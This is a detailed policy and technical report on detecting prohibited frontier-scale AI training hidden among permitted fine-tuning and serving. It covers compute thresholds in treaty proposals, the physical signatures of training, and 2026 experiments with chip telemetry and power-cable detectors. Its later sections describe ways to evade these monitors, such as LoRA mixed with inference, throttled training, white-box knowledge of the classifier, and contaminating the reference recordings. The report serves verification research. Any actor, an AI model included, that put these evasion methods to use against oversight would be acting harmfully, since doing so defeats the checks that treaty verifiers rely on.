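# Detecting prohibited frontier-scale AI training among permitted fine-tuning and inference

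## What would the agreement forbid, and what would it still allow?

Proposals for international limits on AI usually focus on computation. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and outsiders can count chips and measure electricity use far more easily than they can track ideas. Such an agreement would cap the size of new training runs but let people keep using existing models.

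Suppose a state signs an agreement not to train new AI models from scratch. It still runs open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It offers them to its schools, clinics and ministries, and adapts them to its own laws and languages. Doing this for a whole population takes thousands of chips in large data centres, and the same chips could train a new model from scratch. The other signatories want to know whether the state is keeping its promise. Below, "operator" means the state or company that runs the chips, and "verifier" means the foreign state or international body that checks on it.

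### Training, adapting and serving

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. It processes text as tokens, each a short word or part of one. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of making a model. The weights start out random, and the chips adjust them over trillions of tokens until the predictions become good. Continued pretraining trains all the weights of a finished model further on a large new body of data, often in a national language. Fine-tuning is a smaller round of training that fits a model to a task, style or domain.

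In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. This stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to answer requests, without changing its weights.

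Training after pretraining can add substantially to a model's capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) details figures published in December 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text, but they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's internal capability index. Most of that gain must have come after pretraining. An agreement that capped only pretraining would still allow such gains, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan expects developers under such a cap to rely more on reinforcement learning.

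### Counting the operations

The unit for all of this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind AI chips perform. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. That gives two rules of thumb:

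- training: about 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference: about 2 × parameters for every token the model handles

Both are approximations that leave out some of the computation needed for long documents. For models that use only some of their parameters to process each token, only those active parameters count.

Llama 3.1-405B, for example, is an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists its training at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which by the first rule implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Serving the model takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If twenty million people each used 2,000 tokens a day, serving them would take 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

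That last figure is also the size of training run that the strictest proposal would ban. So a verifier who knew only how many operations a fleet had performed would know very little about whether it had complied, because the same chips can perform both prohibited and permitted operations.

### Where the lines stand

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest proposal and one of the most detailed. It contains a full draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Fine-tuning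 has a separate, lower limit, which Rahman gives as 10^23 FLOP.

The draft would also require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a registered and monitored facility. A cluster's size in H100-equivalents is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of peak speed, the largest cluster allowed outside a registered facility would need about five years to reach the training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

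The draft would allow existing models to stay in use, including some that nobody could lawfully train again. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. Both figures are over the training limit, and both models are open-weight, so a state might well choose to serve them. It could also fine-tune DeepSeek-R1 with up to 10^23 FLOP, about a fortieth of what the original training took. Continued pretraining is harder to classify because it uses the methods of pretraining but starts from an existing model, as fine-tuning does. National language-model projects depend on which of the two limits the definition applies to it.

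The laws already in force set higher compute thresholds, and they allow training above them but impose duties on the developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and it requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). California's SB 53 starts at 10^26 FLOP, requires transparency and incident reports, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for violations.

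*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using a compute threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and argues that regulators should update it over time. A badly set filter causes some unnecessary paperwork or lets a model avoid some scrutiny. A ban has no second stage of review, so a badly set ceiling either stops harmless work or permits the training it was meant to prevent.

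Ansari points out that the European and American rules have relied on developers to report their own training compute, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check the figures. A regulator that can issue subpoenas and fines can perhaps accept this, but rival states have much less reason to trust each other's reports.

### What counts as frontier-scale

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. 机器之心 also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. He still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement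 learning use so much of it. But the size of one run has become a poorer guide to what the resulting model can do.

The statement covers most Claude models, but the largest may be exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's biggest models may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that the damage to such agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts the leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Rahman uses an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, released in 2025. "Frontier-scale" at the end of 2026 therefore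 means something like 10^26 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. The draft agreement's ceiling is about a hundred times lower.

Any such ceiling would also allow more capable models over time, because developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so the same capability takes fewer operations each year. Scher and colleagues use a threefold fall per year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a faster fall of about sixfold. At the slower rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be trained under a ceiling of 10^24 in a little over four years. At the faster rate, this would take about two and a half years.

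The number of operations needed can also drop suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture on which current language models rest, cut it by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Their draft therefore restricts research into training methods as well as training itself, though they admit that the research restriction is controversial. If it worked, the ceiling would stay useful for longer. Otherwise, the coalition would have to cut both the ceiling and the size of cluster it monitors by a factor of about three each year, and before long it would be trying to monitor consumer computers.

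Rising budgets, by contrast, create pressure to raise the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the European threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that a regulator must either handle many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. Current advice reflects both pressures. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26, while Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for the American one to be lowered to 10^25. A treaty ceiling would face the same dispute, and rival states would have to agree to every revision.

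### An example fleet

To make detection methods easier to compare, this report uses a fixed example, an invented national serving fleet of 20,000 H100-equivalents. Its chips would cost somewhat over $600 million at the 2025 price. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second but achieves 40% of that in training, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The whole fleet therefore trains at 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and dividing a training run's total FLOP by that speed gives the time it needs.

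| Size of run (FLOP) | What happens at that size | Time on all 20,000 chips | Time on 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Draft agreement requires approval and monitoring | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 10^23 | Draft agreement bans fine-tuning above this | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |
| 10^24 | Draft agreement bans pretraining above this | 35 hours | 14 days |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act duties begin | 14 days | 145 days |
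| 10^26 | California SB 53 duties begin | 145 days | 4 years |

These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. H100 chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic, so training that way could roughly halve the times.

A run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy the entire fleet for a day and a half, or a tenth of it for two weeks. The fleet could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training in a year, so the forbidden run would use 0.4% of its annual capacity. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use 40%, presumably slowing chatbots enough for the public to notice. The choice of ceiling therefore determines how hard a forbidden run is to detect, and it affects which rules a verifier could enforce.

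### What the verifier has to establish

Scher and colleagues say monitoring would begin by working out whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. They would rely first on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips, then on tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips once those exist. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verifier's job into two tasks.

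The verifier has two tasks. The first is to check what the operator declares. If the operator reports that a block of chips was used in March to answer questions from clinics, the verifier must establish that those chips produced those outputs by running the declared model, and that the model, data and code have the properties the rules require. The second is to establish that there is no undeclared use. In known data centres, the verifier must account for every chip's time. It must also look for hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips that the operator never mentioned.

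The tasks can fail separately. The operator of the example fleet could declare 18,000 chips as serving and 2,000 as idle, describe the 18,000 truthfully, and use the other 2,000 to complete a forbidden run in two weeks. Or the operator might declare work for all 20,000 chips but describe some of it falsely. Checking declared work would expose the second deception but miss the first.

Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of chips in use for several months. Five thousand H100s running for two months would reach about 10^25 FLOP at the speed assumed above. Their framework also applies to a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but their assumptions about scale do not. A method they consider promising for a run lasting months may yield far too little evidence in a run lasting 35 hours.

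In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask that detection be reliable and also early enough to give warning before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. An inspector who visited the example fleet once a month could arrive after the run had finished and the model had been copied elsewhere. The verifier therefore needs either to watch continuously or to have the chips leave a record that the operator cannot alter afterwards. Even a perfect record might prove the violation only after the fact, though that would still deter some operators.

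A verifier can miss a forbidden training run or raise a false alarm over permitted work. A false alarm means wrongly accusing a state of breaking a treaty, or demanding to inspect systems that hold its citizens' medical questions and its officials' drafts. After a few false alarms, the state may stop cooperating, or the verifier's own government may stop taking its warnings seriously.

Suppose the verifier splits the example fleet into 20 blocks of 1,000 chips and judges each block once a day, making 7,300 judgements a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP fills about 29 of these block-days, however the operator arranges it among fully occupied blocks. A detector that caught all 29 and wrongly flagged 1% of the permitted work would also produce about 73 false alarms, so most of its alarms would be false even in a year when the operator cheated, and all of them would be false in an honest year. Requiring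 stronger evidence before flagging a block would reduce false alarms but make the detector more likely to miss the run. It may help the verifier that a training run tends to occupy the same chips for days, whereas false alarms may be scattered. How much this helps depends on whether fine-tuning and other lawful jobs also come in long stretches.

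## How do training, fine-tuning and serving differ inside a cluster?

Training and serving both consist mostly of multiplying large matrices. *From Chips to Grids* (Nowicka, 2026), a study of AI's electricity use in Europe, reports that most large clusters do both, with scheduling software that assigns either kind of job to a shared pool of chips. Training and serving differ in how the work is organised, for instance in what the chips keep in memory and when they have to exchange data.

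### One step of training

A training run is a long series of steps. Each step processes a batch of tokens, often several million, and then adjusts the weights. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and handles its own share of the batch.

The step begins with the forward pass, in which each chip runs its tokens through the model's layers to predict what comes next. The chip stores each layer's intermediate results, called activations, because the backward pass needs them. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the example of a 64-layer model that would need 84 terabytes to store all its activations for a batch of four million tokens. Developers usually store only some of them and recalculate the rest.

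In the backward pass, the chip compares the model's predictions with the real text and works back from the last layer to the first. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications, compared with one in the forward pass, so the backward pass takes about twice as much computation. One multiplication produces the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. Epoch AI puts the backward-to-forward ratio at 3:1 for most layers when batches are small, but large training runs use large batches.

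Each chip now has gradients from only its own share of the batch. The chips must combine them before changing any weights, or their copies of the model would diverge. For Llama 3.1-405B, the gradients come to 810 gigabytes per step in 16-bit numbers. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that chips can send the gradients for one layer while they calculate those for the next, so the exchange need not delay training. In practice it often does. Nowicka cites measurements in which 14–32% of all chip hours went to communication with no simultaneous useful calculation.

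Finally, the optimizer uses the gradients to update the model's weights. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counts four bytes for the weight, four for its gradient and four for each of the two averages, or 16 bytes per parameter.

At that rate, training Llama 3.1-405B takes about 6.5 terabytes of memory, as much as 81 H100s hold, not counting activations. No single chip can hold that much, so developers divide the model among many. They can spread out the weights and have each chip fetch a layer shortly before using it, or they can split the multiplications inside each layer, which requires the chips to exchange activations at every layer. Either way, the chips in a large run exchange data throughout each training step.

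### One served request

Serving a request begins with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. The chip fetches each weight from memory and uses it for every token in the prompt, so its arithmetic units stay busy, much as they do in the forward pass of training. It also stores some results for each token in the KV cache so it doesn't have to process the prompt again.

The model then generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read all the weights from memory. imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains that the key quantity is the number of operations the chip performs per byte it fetches. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used for two operations per token, so the chip performs one operation per byte. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the number needed to keep Google's AI chips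 fully busy at about 240 operations per byte. A chip generating text for one user would therefore leave its arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time.

Operators reduce the waste by generating answers for many users together, so that each weight fetched is used for all of them. But the chip must also read a separate KV cache for each user, so memory speed usually remains the limit. In a 64-layer model, the cache for one 8,000-token conversation can take up 8 gigabytes, though many models have designs that shrink it.

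Serving needs the weights but no gradients or running averages. Llama 3.1-405B takes 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, so a group of 16 H100s can hold it with room for users' caches. The chips in such a group exchange activations at every layer, as they would in training. But each group only needs to receive and return text, and doesn't need to communicate with groups serving other users. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a verifier could therefore limit each group's external connections to enough bandwidth for tokens but too little for gradients.

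### The two compared

| | Training all the weights | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | About 6 FLOP per parameter per token, in large batches that keep chips busy | About 2 FLOP per parameter per token; memory speed limits generation |
| Memory | Usually 16 bytes per parameter, plus activations | 2 bytes per parameter or fewer, plus KV caches |
| Traffic | Gradients for the whole model pass between all the groups of chips at every step | Heavy inside a group, little more than text outside it |
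| Power | 7–8 kW per server for days or weeks, with a beat of about one cycle per second | 4–6 kW per server, with no common beat; demand follows users' daily habits |
| Interruption | Can stop and resume from a saved copy | Live users expect a response within a fraction of a second |

The beat in the power row comes from the training steps, in which chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates training with 0.5 to 1.5 of these cycles per second. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours, and the frequency of the beat changes as a result. Generation also runs in steps, but serving software adds and removes requests at each one, so its power draw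 has no steady rhythm.

The power pattern a verifier sees depends on how often the meter takes readings and how many chips it measures. Nowicka's power curves seem to show the opposite of the pattern described above. A chip in training draws a nearly flat 430 watts, while a chip in serving jumps from about 100 watts to over 300 roughly every 25 seconds. But the training curve covers many hours, so a one-second cycle isn't visible, and the serving curve is for a single chip. Across a fleet, the peaks of independent groups partly cancel out.

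Demand for serving rises and falls over a day, while training continues at the same rate all night. Nowicka cites studies in which chatbots received three times as many requests at peak times as in quiet hours, and coding assistants more than thirty times as many.

A training run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's averages, so that it can resume after an interruption. At the standard 12 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of Llama 3.1-405B is 4.9 terabytes. Restarting takes time, and operators avoid it where they can, but a pause doesn't harm the model. A verifier who ordered a fleet to halt for an inspection would therefore disrupt an honest chatbot service more than a forbidden training run.

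### Work that falls in between

Continued pretraining of all the weights has the same memory use, traffic and power draw as pretraining from scratch, even though it starts from downloaded weights. The first training losses would differ, since a randomly initialized model predicts very badly, but the verifier would need trustworthy records from inside the run to see them. Full fine-tuning also goes through the same steps, usually for much less time. Ansari reports that it typically takes under 1% of the compute of pretraining. Kimpson and colleagues model fine-tuning with slower power cycles and deeper dips in power, but those are settings in a simulation, and a large fine-tuning job may not follow them.

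Adapter methods are closer to serving than full fine-tuning is. The best known is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The backward pass must still carry the error through every layer, but it can skip the gradients of the frozen weights, which reduces compute from about 6 FLOP per parameter per token to about 4. Only the new weights need gradients and running averages. If they amount to 1% of the model, gradient traffic falls to about 1% of its level in full fine-tuning. A cluster running LoRA therefore has nearly the same memory contents and outside traffic as a serving cluster, but it also runs a backward pass. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) treats LoRA as a separate class from both inference and full fine-tuning.

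Reinforcement learning mixes inference and training, because the model must generate attempts at each task, known as rollouts, before it can train on them. Generation usually takes most of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements that put its share of each step's time at roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90%. The paper's own smaller tests gave 49% and 58%.

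In reinforcement learning, training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. If the model trains once on everything it generates, inference therefore accounts for only a quarter of the run's FLOP, even though it takes most of the time. The run also occupies chips for longer than pretraining with the same number of FLOP. If inference takes 70% of the time, a reinforcement-learning run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy the example fleet for about three and a half days, compared with 35 hours for pretraining.

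Reinforcement learning can alternate slowly between generating and training, which might help a verifier recognise it. According to *SortedRL* (2026), one round of generation for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters typically takes 15–20 minutes. But newer systems run the two stages at the same time on separate pools of chips, as *ReFlow* (2026) describes. The generating pool then uses the same software as a public chatbot and stays continuously busy. It still differs from ordinary serving, as Gholipour and colleagues point out. Its tasks arrive in batches that the trainer controls, and many of them recur. It also receives new weights after each update, whereas a public service might keep the same weights for weeks. Detecting these differences requires seeing inside the cluster, and some systems already borrow idle serving chips to generate rollouts.

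Bulk generation of synthetic data, text that a model writes for another model to train on, is pure inference, with no backward pass. No user is waiting for the results, so the operator can schedule it overnight, when demand is low. Such text may carry much of the value of an expensive training run. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) claims that the text a model generates during reinforcement learning preserves what the model learned. If so, a large part of the work behind a capable model may look like lawful serving.

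Experiments pose the reverse problem because they are real training, but small enough to be permitted. Under the draft agreement described earlier, runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. One block of 1,000 chips in the example fleet could spend nearly seven hours on a run just under that limit and then start another. A fleet with an active research programme would show signs of training every day without breaking any rule.

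Some permitted work on AI chips is unrelated to language models. Ansari names climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling as workloads that power measurements alone cannot distinguish from AI training. Many simulations advance in small time steps, and in each step the chips calculate and then exchange results with their neighbours. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects regular cycles regardless of their cause. On-chip measurements could help, since scientific codes often use 64-bit numbers while AI training uses 16-bit or smaller ones.

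### Which differences would last

Training has to change the weights, and every method now in large-scale use does so by calculating gradients, which requires a backward pass. The chips also have to combine their updates into a single model, so they must exchange some information about the weights. A run above the ceiling needs a large number of operations, however the operator schedules them. An operator could not remove these features without inventing a different way to train.

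Many of the more visible signs come from the way current software works. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues cut the memory needed to train with Adam from 16 bytes per parameter to 7 by storing the same quantities more compactly, or to 5 when the software can apply each gradient immediately and discard it. They found no measurable loss of quality in tests that included fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters. If this also works at larger scale, training Llama 3.1-405B at 5 bytes per parameter would need about 2 terabytes before activations, two and a half times what its weights occupy in serving. Since users' caches can fill the rest of a serving chip's memory, a verifier would learn very little from the amount of memory in use.

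The pause for exchanging gradients also reflects current practice and could change. Better overlap between computation and communication would shorten the pause and reduce the dip in power. The length of a step depends on the size of the model and the batch, so the power cycle need not repeat once per second. Even exchanging gradients at every step is optional, because low-communication training uses only occasional updates.

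Serving systems can use speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. The chip then does more arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory, which makes generation a little more like prefill or training.

Developers adopt most of these changes to save money, not to evade a treaty. An ordinary software update could cause a detector that relies on today's memory use or power fluctuations to fail or raise more false alarms.

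### Are training and inference converging?

Some researchers expect the distinction between training, fine-tuning and serving to weaken, based on claims about where a model's abilities come from and what the hardware does.

*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that regulators focused on training because that was once where developers created capability. Reasoning models changed this. OpenAI's o1, which Gholipour and colleagues cite, improves both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer. A state could therefore get better results from an existing model without further training by spending more computation on each answer. This part of the argument is well supported, but it concerns whether a training ceiling limits the right thing. A forbidden training run is no harder to detect as a result.

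Ansari warns that classifiers can distinguish training from inference only while the two have distinct computational signatures, and that this may become harder as they converge. Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of this convergence, since it spends much of its time running serving software. Serving is also becoming more like training in some respects. Nowicka describes operators partially retraining deployed models on new data, and AI agents whose tasks run for minutes and so can tolerate delays that a chatbot's users would not.

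Ansari does not measure how quickly the signatures are converging. The evidence for convergence is strong for reinforcement learning and adaptation but weaker for pretraining from scratch, which still requires a backward pass for every batch and must combine updates from all its chips. Longer reasoning and busier agents do not change those requirements.

Amazon, Meta and Groq, however, have built chips specialised for inference, and Nowicka expects the trend to continue because these chips are cheaper to run. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies that verification would need early. A national service built on such chips would be much easier to trust than one built on H100s, though they could still produce rollouts and synthetic data for a training run elsewhere.

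## Can measurements on a single chip reveal training?

Three experiments published in 2026 tested whether training can be recognised from physical measurements of Nvidia chips. One used the chips' built-in sensors, and the other two measured the current in a chip's power cable. None needed access to model weights or users' text, so a state might accept such monitoring even on chips that handle medical questions.

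### The chip's own sensors

Nvidia's NVML software library provides readings of a chip's condition. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine of these readings once a second, covering power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, how busy the chip is, and how much data passes between it and the rest of the computer. Collecting them does not measurably slow the chip, whereas a profiling tool that other researchers used for a similar purpose made programs take at least 13 times as long.

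Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, in machines with up to eight chips. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Almost half of the training runs were disguised.

The researchers tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. A simple rule based on how hard the chip works would therefore not have been enough to identify training, so they looked at how the readings change over time. They cut each recording into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as how much the power varies and whether it follows a repeating pattern. They then fitted a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees that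 each vote on whether a window shows training.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. That error rate is too high for a verifier to act on a single window. If the errors were evenly spread, one chip doing permitted work all day would produce 88 false flags.

### Disguises the classifier had no examples of

The researchers then ran five rounds in which they devised new ways to disguise training, measured how well these worked, and refitted the classifier with examples of them. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. The original classifier missed some families completely, but after refitting it caught every family it had examples of.

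A real operator could choose a disguise that the verifier has never recorded. To test this case, Rahman and Tajdari removed one family of disguises at a time, refitted the classifier on the rest, and tested it on the missing family. The classifier detected an average of 95.2% of training in the 18 families designed without using knowledge of its inner workings. The average across all 20 families, including the two "white-box" families that used such knowledge, was 92.2%.

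These averages overstate how well the classifier would perform against a state, which would not choose its disguise at random. Detection fell to 87% for white-box disguises that trained the whole model and to 43% for those that used LoRA, both of which mixed training with a large amount of inference. A much simpler disguise, training with the chip well below full use, reduced detection to 59% without any inside knowledge.

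Rahman and Tajdari describe the white-box case as a "disaster scenario" in which a developer has infiltrated the regulator and stolen the classifier. A LessWrong post, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline*, argues that developer access to the classifier should be the normal assumption. Rival states would each insist on inspecting any detector that could be used to accuse them of cheating, so the agreement itself would give the operator a copy. The post suggests keeping only the timing and choice of measurements secret. This argument seems right for a treaty between states that distrust each other, and if so, negotiators should plan around the white-box results.

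The classifier did better when several chips worked together. In machines with up to eight chips, it caught at least 99.6% of training in every multi-chip disguise it hadn't seen before. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the distinctive communication between the chips. But none of the nine readings directly measures the fast links between chips, so the classifier must have picked up their effects on other readings. A forbidden run would need far more than eight chips, which might make it even easier to recognise, but nobody has tested this classifier on a larger cluster.

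Rahman and Tajdari say their tests also left out serving many users at once, which is the example fleet's main job. The false-alarm rate for a national chatbot service may therefore be higher or lower than the 3.06% in the tests.

The classifier's accuracy on a new type of chip depends on which chips it was fitted to. When the researchers fitted it to recordings from one data-centre chip, it was generally more than 90% accurate on another. When they fitted it to a consumer chip, it was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. But when they pooled recordings from eight chip models and tested it on a ninth, it was at least 99% accurate, whichever model they left out. Many of the same programs probably ran on several of the chips, so this is a better test of new hardware than of new software. All nine models were made by Nvidia, so a verifier would need new recordings for a fleet of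 Huawei chips.

### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp measured a single Nvidia H200 without using the chip's own reports. They put a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in electric current, around the power cable and made five-second recordings at about ten million readings a second.

The researchers made 930 recordings of ordinary work. Of these, 680 came from 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three forms of training. The other 250 covered 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. The researchers again used random forests, one to separate AI from other work and one to separate training from inference. Together, the two put 97% of recordings in the right class when tested on models that were absent from the fitting data.

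The optimizer update was the most recognisable part of training. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip does less arithmetic and draws a quieter current than in the forward and backward passes. Most of the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second, so a verifier could use much slower equipment. Accuracy was still about 95% with only one reading in 256.

Gargiulo and Kulp added 680 recordings of four disguises. They tested the classifier on each disguise after fitting it to the other three, and it caught at least 99% of training in three of the four cases. The exception was again LoRA training mixed with a lot of inference, where updates took up only about 1% of each recording. The classifier caught between 48% and 88% of that training (95% confidence interval, based on the 17 models).

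The researchers then added a rule that searches for the brief, deep dip in current during an update. This raised detection of the LoRA disguise to at least 98%. They wrote the rule to catch that disguise, so the figure does not show how well it would work against an unfamiliar one. They chose its threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms in their recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule caused a few extra false alarms.

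All four disguises slowed training. Across the four models for which the paper lists the slowdown, it ranged from 28% to 69%, so a disguised run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long as an undisguised one. If the same slowdowns applied to a large cluster, a run of 10^24 FLOP on the whole example fleet would take two to five days instead of 35 hours, a delay that a determined state could easily tolerate. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 200 to 470 days instead of 145. Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguises are uneconomic at frontier scale, which is plausible for runs of 10^26 FLOP but not if the ceiling is as low as 10^24.

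LoRA, the disguise that worked best in both experiments, also has limited use for a forbidden run, because it leaves a model's original weights frozen and pretraining has to set all of them. The lowest detection rates are therefore better evidence about hidden fine-tuning than about hidden pretraining. The operator could instead use disguises that train the whole model, but those were easier to detect in most of the tests.

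The recordings are limited in two ways. The inference recordings contain only prefill and none of the word-by-word generation that takes up much of a chatbot's time. Every training recording contains at least one complete optimizer update, but a single step in a very large run can last longer than five seconds. Scher and Thiergart use 6.2 seconds for Llama 3.1-405B, so some five-second recordings of that run would have contained no update. Longer recordings would fix this.

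### Comparing a chip with its own permitted work

A classifier of this kind needs examples of the training it is supposed to find. Scher and Thiergart proposed recording the permitted work instead and flagging anything that differs from it. Inspectors would have temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips were running a particular permitted model, and record measurements such as power draw. They would need to see the code again only if the measurements stopped matching or the operator introduced a new kind of work. This should be harder to fool than an ordinary classifier, because hidden training would have to resemble one specific permitted job rather than just look unlike the verifier's examples of training.

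In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested the idea on one H200, also with a Rogowski coil. He made 23.4 hours of recordings and fitted a one-class detector, which learns only from examples of permitted work, in this case prefill, generation and idling. The detector repeatedly splits the examples at random. An unusual window is isolated after fewer splits than a typical one, so it gets a higher score. Kimpson set the threshold so that 95% of windows from separate recordings of permitted work scored below it. These recordings and the ones used for fitting together form the detector's reference.

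The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training under five types of disguise of which it had no examples. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the chip was generating text for users.

Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor for a day, raising an alarm whenever it flagged three of five consecutive windows. That day's recordings included 188 usable episodes, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in which training alternated with serving. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, but in 47 cases the alarm was already on when the episode began.

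The monitor raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time, including when the alarm came. With only 28 minutes of serving, the test cannot rule out a rate of up to about six false alarms an hour on each chip, which would make the method useless for a large fleet. The only language model tested had 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times fewer than Llama 3.1-405B, and the disguises did not include the LoRA mixture that had caused problems for the other two detectors.

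Kimpson's results also cast doubt on how well ordinary classifiers transfer. He rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published data and applied them to his own recordings, which came from the same model of chip. The version fitted to data that included disguises labelled all of his prefill as training. The version fitted without them rarely made that mistake, but it missed every window of one hidden training run. Differences in the workloads and measuring equipment may explain part of this, but a verifier could not have known in advance which error to expect.

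### How a bad reference can hide training

The one-class method depends on reference recordings, which inspectors make while the operator controls the chips. If inspectors forgot to record some kind of permitted work, they would usually notice the mistake and make a new recording. For example, when Kimpson left idling and prefill out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time.

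Training that gets into the reference has the opposite effect. The threshold sits near the top of the scores for supposedly permitted work. Training windows have high scores, so once they make up about 5% of the recordings that set the threshold, they push it up to their own level. When Kimpson added 18 training windows (90 seconds) to the 340 windows of permitted work, detection of the best-hidden run fell from 100% to zero. False alarms also fell, because permitted work was now further below the threshold, so the monitor would have seemed to the verifier to be working better.

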